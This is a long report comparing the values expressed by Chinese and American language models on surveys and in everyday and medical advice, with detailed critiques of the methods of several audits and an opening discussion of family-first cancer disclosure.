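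Appealing to Confucian culture is a weak defence of lying. Confucian ethics values harmony, but it also values righteousness and trustworthiness, and Hu and colleagues say concealment conflicts with both. Nie argues that truthfulness was a basic Confucian duty for doctors. Fan's principle also seems to require more than many families do, because a patient who does not know she has cancer can hardly take part in a harmonious decision about it.

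The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that Western patients also usually decide with relatives, friends and advisers, and so are "individualists in theory but not in practice" (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025, *Empowering Patient Autonomy*). He and his co-authors argue that people need such help to understand their options and to work out what their own values imply. They accept that real differences remain, including the use of euphemism and concealment in some cultures, and that relatives can put improper pressure on a patient.

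Levy's point narrows the disagreement about who takes part in a decision, but not the one about concealment. An American who discusses her chemotherapy with her children knows that she has cancer, so she can ask them questions that a Chinese patient cannot ask if her children have told her only that she has a lump.

American medical ethics also has exceptions. I.M. Matters (2008), a magazine for American internists, discusses two sons who insist that a hospital doctor not tell their mother she is dying, because cancer terrifies her and people in Russia consider such news cruel. Traditionally, doctors may withhold information in an emergency, when the patient has waived her right to it, or when telling her would cause clear and serious harm. If the mother waives her right, her sons can decide for her, much as in a Chinese hospital, except that she has chosen this arrangement.

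Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or leave both to their families. Asking would respect both the 47% of Korean Americans who favoured telling the patient and those who did not. A doctor can ask before the test results arrive, but a friend or chatbot advising the son has no access to his mother and can only suggest that he find out how much she wants to know.

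## How Chinese and American models answer values surveys

Researchers have given values questionnaires to Chinese and American models, often comparing the answers with those of people in both countries. Most of these studies found that Chinese and American models give similar answers, which are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. Two other studies found that Chinese models express more collectivist or more Chinese values, but their evidence is weaker.

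### Ten Chinese and ten American models

Haslett and colleagues published the most thorough of these audits in December 2025. The American models they tested came from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4), OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash) and Meta (Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick). The Chinese models came from DeepSeek (V2-Lite and V3), Alibaba (Qwen2.5 and Qwen3), Moonshot (Kimi 1.5 and Kimi K2), Baidu (Ernie 4.5), Zhipu (GLM-4-Plus), 01.AI (Yi-34B) and Baichuan (Baichuan2). The audit mistakenly lists Baichuan2 under Baidu.

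Each model replied only with a number when rating the MFQ-2 statements and answering 19 of the WVS questions on how justifiable an action is, including divorce, euthanasia, the death penalty and terrorism. The models were not asked the child-rearing questions, on which Chinese respondents seem less keen on obedience than Americans.

Haslett and colleagues asked every question in both English and Chinese. They also varied the persona, the identity that a prompt assigns to the model. Some prompts included "You are from China", some included "You are from the USA", and some assigned no persona. They ran each of the six combinations of language and persona 20 times, for a total of about 132,000 requests.

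### How to measure whether two sets of answers are alike

Suppose a model and two people rate three actions from 1 to 10. The ratings below are invented, and the number after each arrow is the same rating after standardising:

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Corporal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 → 1.02 | 6 → 0.34 | 1 → −1.36 |
| American | 7 → 1.22 | 4 → 0 | 1 → −1.22 |
| Chinese | 3 → 0 | 2 → −1.22 | 4 → 1.22 |

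Standardising, or z-scoring, corrects for the rating habits described earlier. The model's three ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.94, so its 8 for divorce becomes (8 − 5)/2.94 = 1.02.

Cosine similarity then compares two rows of standardised ratings, *a* and *b*. It multiplies them question by question, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two rows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

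For the model and the American, the products add up to 2.91. Each row has a length of √3, so the similarity is 2.91/3 = 0.97. For the model and the Chinese person, it is −0.69. A similarity of 1 means two respondents have the same pattern of answers, 0 means their patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. After z-scoring, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

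Without z-scoring, the two similarities would be 0.99 and 0.74, because raw ratings are all positive and so almost any two people look alike. However, z-scoring removes information about how strong someone's views are. If the American had answered 5, 4 and 3 instead of 7, 4 and 1, the similarity to the model would still be 0.97.

### Closer to Americans in both groups

Haslett and colleagues calculated this similarity between each model and each person. They compared Americans with the models' English answers and Chinese people with the models' Chinese answers, and did not assign the models a persona. They then estimated how much the similarity depended on the person's nationality, the model's origin, and the combination of the two.

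On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was about a tenth smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, the gap was about 0.18, and the audit found no sign that it depended on where the company was based.

The models still didn't closely match individual Americans. Across all prompts with a persona, the average similarity between a model and a person was 0.43 on the WVS and 0.21 on the MFQ-2.

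The Chinese participants' MFQ-2 answers varied so widely that even their own average fitted individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese participants. Haslett and colleagues therefore used that average as a baseline and found that the difference in fit was much larger for each of the 20 models.

The claim that all 20 models lean American fully holds only for the MFQ-2. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 refused in every run to rate some WVS actions, such as abortion, so the main WVS comparison covers 15 models. More models answered when the prompt gave them a nationality. That second analysis left out only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B and showed the same pattern. A refusal is also a kind of answer, but this method can't score it, even when it reflects a company's choice to train its model not to answer questions about abortion.

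### The questions behind the result

To find out which questions made the models look American, Haslett and colleagues removed one question at a time and recalculated the similarities. On the MFQ-2, removing the six care statements shrank the gap by 0.056, or about a third. The models rated care highly, as Americans did, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models.

By contrast, leaving out either authority or loyalty made the models look even more American. This matters for the advice the son wants, because the statement about obeying parents belongs to authority. The models' American lean on this questionnaire comes from compassion for anyone who suffers, not from any special disregard for parents.

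No WVS question affected the gap as much as care did on the MFQ-2. Removing homosexuality shrank the gap by 0.028, corporal punishment by 0.025, casual sex by 0.019, wrongly claiming government benefits by 0.018, and abortion and divorce by less than 0.01 each. On the first three questions, the models shared the American views described earlier. Like Americans, they rated benefit fraud as less justifiable than Chinese respondents did. The model's origin made a clear difference only on homosexuality, which Chinese models rated slightly more justifiable than American models did, contrary to the stereotype.

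Chinese prompts and personas changed the answers only modestly. On the WVS, asking in a respondent's language raised the similarity to that respondent by 0.042, and giving the model the respondent's nationality raised it by 0.038. The corresponding figures for the MFQ-2 were 0.017 and 0.014. The gap between countries shrinks by twice each effect, because a Chinese prompt moves the answers closer to Chinese respondents and further from Americans. By these figures, switching from an English prompt and American persona to Chinese ones would cut the WVS gap from about 0.38 to about 0.22. This is a bit more than the "slightly" that Haslett and colleagues report, but most of the gap remains. A Chinese persona moved American models a little more than Chinese ones.

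### Other audits that found little difference

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's current 24-question survey to two Chinese and four American models. The survey produces scores on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). For each model they added up the six differences between its scores and a country's published scores, so a lower total means a closer match. These are the totals without a persona:

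| Model | English prompt: distance to US | English prompt: distance to China | Chinese prompt: distance to US | Chinese prompt: distance to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.3 | 245.3 | 145.3 | 195.8 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 222.8 | 98.5 | 213.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 | 136.5 | 186.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155.0 | 240.0 | 182.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4 | 191.8 | 127.8 | 185.3 | 227.8 |

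Both DeepSeek models gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of China, whether asked in English or Chinese. The only models closer to China were two American ones, GPT-4 when asked in English and GPT-4.1 when asked in Chinese.

These distances are uncertain. To get the models to answer, Luther and Brown asked about "the average person" instead of the model itself, so the scores may reflect how a model describes people in general. The scoring formulas also include a constant, *C*, that each researcher chooses. Individualism, for instance, is 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*, where *m*₁, *m*₄, *m*₆ and *m*₉ are the average ratings, with 1 the most important, for personal time, job security, interesting work, and a job that family and friends respect. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) points out that nobody has published the constants behind the countries'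 scores, so the true distance between a model and a country is unknown.

Luther and Brown set each constant so that the scores from all their prompts centred on 50, which means adding another model could shift every model's position. But their main finding holds under at least one reasonable alternative, which is to centre the scores on only the prompts without a persona. That would put DeepSeek-V3, asked in English, about 81 points from the United States and 268 from China.

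In *Divergence or Fusion?*, Ma, Tong and colleagues asked 11 Chinese and nine American models to rank 25 values that suit an AI system, such as accuracy, helpfulness, empathy and preventing harm. They used this list instead of a human questionnaire. They averaged the ranks within five dimensions of five values each and found no significant difference between Chinese and American models on any dimension. Models from both countries tended to put protection from harm and accuracy first and personal matters such as pleasure and emotional expression last. When the researchers grouped models by the similarity of their rankings, every group contained models from both countries.

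With only 20 models, this audit could easily have missed a moderate difference. Its list of 25 values also favours agreement, because every company wants its model to be accurate and harmless, and customers don't want a chatbot that pursues its own pleasure. Two models could rank these values identically and still give different advice about whether a daughter should marry against her parents' wishes.

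Describing the models as "more American than Chinese" may also be too narrow. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025) asked ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the WVS in 11 languages. The models answered very similarly whatever their origin, giving fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on matters such as social tolerance. Their answers best matched those from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. An audit that compared models only with Chinese and American respondents would classify a model with Dutch values as American.

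The models also don't match the average American especially well. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared 21 models' judgments of 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models were harsher than the public about cruelty and unfairness and more lenient about disloyalty and disobedience, which is roughly how American liberals differ from conservatives. Larger and more capable models were further from the public. On this test, V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were closer to the public than the newer models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

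### Audits that found Chinese values in Chinese models

In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that two Chinese models, ChatGLM2 and Ernie, leaned towards collectivism and two American ones, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, towards individualism. They gave the models 472 moral choices in Chinese, which GPT-3.5 had drafted from words for bad behaviour, such as "loud shouting". Each option represented one or two principles, and the researchers ranked the principles by how often each model favoured them. Public safety and social order ranked high for Ernie, while respect for individual wishes ranked high for GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

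Liu and colleagues also gave the same choices to 30 Chinese university students, and the results give this conclusion mixed support. ChatGLM2's ranking of principles was closest to the students' ranking, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini agreed more with the students' actual choices. Haslett and colleagues describe the students as a stand-in for Westerners, but Liu and colleagues treat them as Chinese and suggest that ChatGLM2's ranking matched theirs because the model and the students share a national background.

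Differences in model ability could explain part of the result. Liu and colleagues also took the Chinese models' lack of certainty as a sign of culture, since Chinese thought values moderation. ChatGLM2 answered that it was "not very certain" in 43% of cases, while Gemini answered that it was extremely certain in 89%. But ChatGLM2's low certainty may also reflect confusion, because it is a small model with about 6 billion weights and judged a word consistently across two phrasings of the question only 58% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-3.5. The researchers left out the least certain choices when they ranked principles, so ChatGLM2's ranking is based on little more than half of its answers.

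A newer audit, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026), also found that models reflect their home countries. It tested whether GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site. The same four models had scored how agreement with each statement related to Hofstede's dimensions, and people checked a sample of the scores. For example, the American models agreed that everyone should be able to choose the time and manner of their own death, while the Chinese models disagreed, which counted as collectivist. On all six dimensions, the two groups differed in the same direction as Hofstede's scores for the United States and China.

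That result used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. Choosing statements this way guarantees a difference between the groups, so only the direction of the difference is informative. The researchers also asked the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, which mixes the effect of language with that of origin.

Their full results, which cover every relevant statement and both languages, show a much smaller divide. On a scale from −2 to 2, the individualism scores in English were 0.35 for Llama, 0.19 for DeepSeek, 0.15 for GPT and 0.04 for Qwen. DeepSeek scored slightly higher than GPT, and the gap between the two American models was larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. In Chinese, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all scored 0.12 or 0.13. Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek departs from Hofstede's picture of China on several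 dimensions, while Qwen fits it well. With only two models per country, unusual results from Qwen alone could look like a Chinese pattern.

The age and size of the models probably account for some of the disagreement between audits. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that small and large versions of the same model differed more in their expressed values than different models did. Liu and colleagues tested a small Chinese model alongside much stronger American ones. Haslett and colleagues included newer and larger Chinese models, which companies may also have trained on data closer to that of their American rivals. The choice of people to compare the models with also matters. Thirty students can't represent China, and Hofstede's country scores reduce a whole population to six numbers. Haslett and colleagues instead compared models with thousands of individuals.

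### How many independent cases there are

Haslett and colleagues' estimates have very small standard errors, around 0.001 in the analysis of prompts and personas. The main WVS comparison matches each of 5,165 people with each of 15 models, which makes more than 77,000 pairs. But these pairs aren't separate pieces of evidence about national origin, because they all involve the same 15 models. Comparing a few models with thousands of people can measure those models precisely and still give little evidence about Chinese or American models in general.

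Running each questionnaire 20 times doesn't help with this problem either. Asseri and Asseri asked one model each question 30 times, got almost identical answers, and did not count the repetitions as independent observations.

The effective sample size for origin is closer to the number of companies. Models from one company share data, staff and training methods, and Kirgis found that they also cluster together in their moral judgements. The 20 models came from four American and seven Chinese companies, and refusals left only six of the Chinese companies in each WVS analysis. There are 210 ways to pick four companies out of ten, so even if every American company had scored higher than every Chinese one, chance alone would produce that result once in 210 times. Yet in the analysis with personas, the published odds against chance for the effect of origin on the WVS are about two trillion to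 one, a false precision that comes from treating every pair as independent.

This objection undermines the 0.03 difference between Chinese and American models much more than the 0.30 lean towards Americans. One or two unusual companies could easily produce such a small difference. The lean towards Americans appeared in every company's models, so it doesn't depend on which ones Haslett and colleagues chose.

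### Whether a questionnaire measures anything in a model

A model has no upbringing to draw on when asked whether obedience to parents is an important virtue, and its answer may depend on how the question is formatted. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

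The answer options offered can matter even more. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced an uneven ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Haslett and colleagues did not vary the format, so their results are open to this criticism. Z-scoring does not remove a quirk that affects some questions more than others. But random instability would push some models towards Chinese respondents and others towards Americans, so it can't easily explain why so many models from different companies lean the same way on two questionnaires, though a quirk they all share could explain this.

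Questionnaires designed for people may also group a model's answers wrongly. In the theory behind the MFQ-2, care and fairness are linked in people. Kirgis found little link between them across models, but a close one between care and both authority and purity. Kirgis suggests that all companies train their models to avoid anything toxic, which would raise a model's care score regardless of its other values. A high care score might then reflect a safety policy more than a moral outlook. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review of psychological tests on models, also finds that models tend to favour avoiding harm, but warns that test results need not imply stable moral beliefs.

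The nearest thing to a replication on 2026 models is by Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With only one Chinese model, they could not test the effect of origin. They did test what brings a model's answers closer to those of people in 13 groups defined by country and language, including Americans and Chinese. The table shows how much closer the answers came, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the model's answers to plain English questions. Negative numbers mean that the answers moved further away:

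| Model | Local language only | Country label | Local persona | Prediction of a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Adding a country label to the prompt, which states where the user is from (such as "I am from India"), made little difference, and for Qwen it slightly worsened the match. Three of the four models came clearly closest when asked to predict what a local person would say, and China was among the countries where this helped most. Gemini's figures are less certain because it gave no usable answer to between 14% and 21% of the questions.

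These models can therefore predict Chinese opinion better than their own answers suggest. A model might rate divorce as an American would, yet predict fairly well how someone in China would rate it. The advice given to a user like the son could depend heavily on whether the model gives its default answer or uses what it has learned about families like his.

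## How Chinese and American models advise on family, work and relationships

Researchers have studied everyday advice less than survey answers, and with fewer Chinese models. In existing comparisons, Chinese and American models mostly make the same choices, putting personal growth ahead of connection and honesty ahead of loyalty. In a small experiment conducted in Chinese, one Chinese model treated a family decision differently, but a second answered much as the American models did.

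### Growth ahead of connection

Chen and colleagues' February 2026 study uses 5,728 real-life dilemmas posted on Reddit, an American discussion site. Of these, 3,095 came from a forum for advice from women, 1,760 from one on careers, 484 from one on friendship and 389 from one for advice from men. An earlier project had reduced each post to a situation, two options, and the benefits and drawbacks of each.

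The researchers gave GPT-4o each dilemma and asked it to name, in one to four words, the main value behind each option. GPT-4o produced 2,288 different labels. Two of the researchers checked 800 of its answers and accepted 92%. Software then grouped labels with similar meanings in three rounds, and GPT-4o named the groups. For example, "perseverance in love" went into "loyalty in relationship", then into "commitment", and finally into "benevolence and connection". The other three broad values were security and stability, achievement and impact, and exploration and growth.

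GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each situation and its two options, without the costs and benefits, and had to reply "Option 1" or "Option 2". Chen and colleagues summarised the choices with a winning rate. For two values *i* and *j*, it is

*Rᵢⱼ* = (times the model chose *i* over *j*) / (dilemmas that set *i* against *j*)

A value's overall rate is the average against the other three values:

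*Rᵢ* = (*Rᵢⱼ* + *Rᵢₖ* + *Rᵢₗ*) / 3

If a model chose connection over growth in 40% of the dilemmas between the two, over security in 45% and over achievement in 44%, connection's winning rate would be 0.43. A rate of 0.5 means that a value wins as often as it loses.

Chen and colleagues published the differences between these rates. Every win for one value is a loss for another, so the four rates must average 0.5, and the differences imply roughly these figures:

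| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and growth | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Achievement and impact | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Security and stability | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Benevolence and connection | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

All three models ranked connection last, by a margin too large to be chance. DeepSeek's rate for connection falls between those of the two American models, so these results don't suggest that it gives relationships more weight. DeepSeek favoured achievement over security, while the American models showed no clear preference between the two. This difference could easily be specific to DeepSeek rather than typical of Chinese models.

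It is less clear that the models undervalue connection, because the winning rate also depends on what people post about. In the friendship forum, growth's rate exceeded connection's by about 0.33 in all three models, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 in the forum for advice from women. People often post about a friend because the friend has hurt them, and "connection" may then mean staying close to someone who treats them badly. Many human advisers would also tell them to end the friendship. The study has no human answers to the same choices, so it can't show whether the models value connection less than people do.

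The posts were also all in English, so DeepSeek probably drew less on what it had learned from Chinese text. And because the models were forced to choose between set options, they could not advise someone to take the job in the city and come home every other weekend, as a real reply might well do.

### Truth ahead of loyalty

In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) used GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet to write 1,730 dilemmas in which both choices are right. They based the dilemmas on four conflicts between values described by the ethicist Rushworth Kidder. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife and must either urge him to confess or keep his secret.

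The researchers put each dilemma to 20 models in four ways. They asked the model to choose between the two actions, asked whether the first was better than the second, and then repeated both questions with the actions swapped. They counted a preference only if all four answers agreed, and dropped nine models that contradicted themselves too often. On average, the remaining 11 chose:

- truth over loyalty in 93% of cases
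- the long term over the short term in 84%
- the community over the individual in 72%
- mercy over justice in 68%

These percentages probably overstate how one-sided the models are, because each model's score leaves out the dilemmas on which it wavered, about a quarter of them for Qwen2-72B. The honest option can also be fairly gentle. The woman in the example only has to press her brother to tell her sister-in-law himself, which many people would call loyal as well as truthful.

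The preference for community can be consistent with the claim that models are individualist, because "community" here means the needs of a group or its majority rather than duty to one's parents. A model could favour a public park over one person's property and still tell a daughter to marry whom she likes.

*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents these results as a comparison of China and the West, and concludes that models from both rank the values in the same way. The paper reprints its charts of the choices from Yuan and colleagues, so it is not a second test. The original evidence for Chinese models is also thin, because five of the seven were among the models dropped, leaving only Qwen2-72B and Yi-1.5-34B.

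Liu, Gu and colleagues also say that the models were most rigid when choosing between the individual and the community, which they interpret as a deep collectivism shared across countries. Yuan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they added good or bad consequences to the two actions, choices between individual and community shifted more than choices in any other conflict except justice versus mercy.

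A model's size mattered more than its country of origin in that test. Yuan and colleagues attached bad consequences to the action a model had chosen and good ones to the alternative. GPT-4o then switched its choice in 5.6% of cases, and Qwen2-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B switched in 9% to 10%. The much smaller Qwen2-7B switched in 32%, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, in 21%.

Newer models show a similar pattern when loyalty conflicts with the law. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested four American models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and o3-mini) and two Chinese ones (Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1). In each prompt, someone sees a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative commit fraud, burglary or assault. The researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself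 would.

All six models were more likely to report a crime when it was more serious, and less likely when the relationship to the offender was closer. They nearly always answered that reporting was right, but predicted that people would often stay silent. Asked about a best friend who breaks into a house, for instance, o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend but that people don't. The models' own decisions were closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions of what people would do.

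So the models can predict that loyalty will sway people, but it mostly doesn't sway their own answers. Similarly, models are better at predicting how Chinese respondents will answer a survey than at giving those answers themselves. The study doesn't compare Chinese and American models directly, and answering yes or no about a burglary is quite different from giving advice about a parent.

### American models and users in ten countries

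In practice, people ask models open questions and get several paragraphs back. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, published in April 2026, an independent researcher collected full replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to ten dilemmas. In one, a student hates the degree their parents borrowed money to pay for. In another, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In a third, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home.

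All three models are American, so the audit can't show whether national origin matters. It is meant to measure how far the models' advice is from the values of users in ten countries.

The researcher used four versions of each prompt:

1. English, with no country stated (scored only for the United States)
2. the local language, with no country stated
3. the local language, with a country label
4. English, with the same country label

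The other nine countries got the last three versions, which made 840 replies in all. Two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The researcher averaged the two scores and subtracted the user's country's score on a World Values Survey question, converted to the same range. A positive difference is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than people in that country.

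The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. By country, it ranged from +1.85 for Nigeria to −0.43 for Japan. The audit's tables also make it possible to work out the two numbers behind each gap, averaged over the ten dilemmas:

| User's country | Advice | Survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
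| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Nigerian and Japanese users got rather similar advice. Their gaps differ by about 2.3 points, but differences in the survey scores account for about 2.1 of those. The audit names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but in its own tables China's gap and Russia's, which is about +1.2, are both larger than India's.

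The gaps are therefore meaningful only if the two scales match, and there is little reason to think they do. The judges' 3 means balanced advice, while a 3 on the survey is the middle of the range on a question about a topic such as religion or authority. Nobody has shown that a person who scores 3 on the survey would give advice that the judges score as 3. Even Americans got advice 0.65 points more individualist than their survey score, which could mean that the models are more individualist than Americans, or just that the judges' scale produces higher scores. Settling this would require human answers to the same dilemmas, scored in the same way.

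Another problem is that the audit's worked example compares a reply with India's average over all five survey questions used, instead of India's score on the relevant question. In the example, a reply to an Indian woman whose husband wants her to stop working scores 3.9, and subtracting the average of 2.08 gives a gap of +1.82. The audit's table of survey scores gives India 1.00 on the relevant question, which would make the gap +2.90.

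A score of 1.00 is hard to believe. If answers were converted using the ends of each question's scale, as the audit reports, every Indian respondent would have had to give the most collectivist answer possible. More likely, the conversion gave 1 to the lowest-scoring country and 5 to the highest. The survey scores would then show only where a country stands relative to others, so subtracting them from a judge's score would make no sense.

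The audit may also have used the wrong survey questions. Besides the two question numbers noted earlier, two more don't match their topics. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, the number the audit gives for deference to authority belongs to a question about confidence in the government, and the number it gives for women's roles belongs to one about confidence in universities. The number it gives for divorce belongs to a question about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

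Japan's score suggests that these may be more than numbering errors. The audit gives Japan 5.00 on divorce, the most individualist score possible. In the data in IHSN's catalogue, 81% of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing, which would also produce a very high score (about 4.6 if converted as the audit describes). If the audit used the authority question for its divorce score, its conclusion that models reproduce an outdated stereotype of Japan loses much of its support.

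The same doubt applies to the results by topic. The gaps were largest for the woman's career (+1.85), an arranged marriage (about +1.8) and an unhappy marriage (+1.44). The only clearly negative gap (−0.26) was for an employee who wants to challenge a manager. The audit interprets this as models being individualist about private life and deferential at work, but it may have compared advice about managers with trust in the government.

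The comparisons between prompts are sounder because they don't rely on the survey. They show that models gave more family-minded advice, which has a lower score, to some users who said where they were from. When Chinese users wrote in Mandarin without naming their country, the advice averaged 3.95. When they added that they were from China, the average fell to 3.50. It fell about as much for Mexico but did not fall for Germany.

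Changing only the language had smaller effects. With the country label in place, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference.

The individualist lean in the replies may also reflect how the dilemmas are written, since most of the users say what they want. The student feels "suffocated every day", and the wife writes that she doesn't want to give up her career. A model that simply takes users' wishes seriously would score as individualist here, so the audit doesn't isolate the models' defaults.

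### A call home to a worker in Shenzhen

In July 2026, Pakes ran a small blog experiment, described in *The Missing Sentence*, that asked Chinese and American models an open-ended question in Chinese. Pakes wrote as a 28-year-old woman working in Shenzhen, a large city in southern China. Her ageing parents keep urging her to come home, where they have found her a stable job, but her work has good prospects and she likes the city. She asks the models what she should do.

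Pakes ran this prompt five times each on Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), DeepSeek, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and five more times on Gemini with extended thinking turned on. The main measure was whether a reply contained any sentence, such as "it's your life", that made her own wishes the deciding factor.

| Model | Country | Replies with such a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 0 of 5 |
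| DeepSeek | China | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, extended thinking | United States | 5 of 5 |

The sentence appears in 5 of 10 replies from Chinese models (50%) and 13 of 15 from American ones (87%). This difference is in the expected direction, but it comes entirely from Kimi K3. Without Kimi K3, the Chinese share is 100%. If Pakes had tested Kimi K3 instead of DeepSeek, the Chinese share would have been 0%.

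As in the survey audits, repeated answers from the same models are not independent evidence about countries. The 25 replies come from only four companies, two in each country, and the replies from the two Chinese companies differ as much as they could. An audit like that of Chen and colleagues, in which DeepSeek is the only Chinese model, could miss such a difference.

The replies also don't fit well with a contrast between a collectivist China and an individualist America. In four of its five replies, DeepSeek told her that true filial piety (the duty of children to their parents) means living her own life well and being strong enough to support her parents. Gemini with extended thinking made much the same argument. Pakes first thought this was a Western idea expressed in Chinese terms but, after seeing it more often from DeepSeek, suspected that it comes from Chinese advice forums. That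 is plausible, though Pakes had no evidence from the forums.

Kimi K3 didn't tell her to obey, either. One of its replies leaned towards staying in Shenzhen, and another asked whether she was resisting only because she didn't want to admit defeat. All five of its replies treated the decision as something to negotiate with her parents. GPT-5.5 instead asked in four of five replies whether she would consider going home if her parents weren't pressing her, as if the right choice were the one she would make without considering their wishes.

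All 25 replies advised her to negotiate two or three more years in Shenzhen with definite goals, visit and call more often, and arrange health insurance for her parents. Forcing the models to choose between staying and going would have hidden this agreement. It would also have hidden their difference over who gets to decide, which resembles the dispute over family consent in Chinese hospitals.

The experiment is an illustration. With one dilemma and five runs per model, it is far too small to establish anything about Kimi K3, let alone China. Pakes doesn't read Chinese and relied on machine translation and keyword searches, and no native speaker had checked the results by publication. Claude, made by a competitor of all four companies, helped design the test, scored the replies first and drafted much of the post. Pakes then scored the main measure without looking at Claude's scores and agreed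 with them on all 25 replies.

Pakes also deleted the original chats, keeping copies of the text but no proof of which model versions had written it. The models ran with different amounts of reasoning, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were not their companies' best models. Kimi K3 had been out for two days. Pakes offers several guesses about why Kimi K3 differs, including the influence of the people who rated its answers during training, and notes that an update could make the difference disappear.

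## How models handle conflicts of values in medical advice

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 tested models on medical dilemmas. Chinese models mostly scored within or near the range of American models, which often differed widely from each other. None of these audits included the son's question, and no published test seems to compare Chinese and American models on family-first disclosure.

### Sixty short dilemmas

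Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 dilemmas in English. Each describes a situation in about 18 words and asks whether to take a proposed action. A third of the cases concern clinical practice, and the rest concern technology, research and public health. Each model answered yes or no to every case three times:

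| Model | Country | Answered yes | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 44.4% | 85% of cases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 38.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 38.9% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | United States | 16.7% | 100% |

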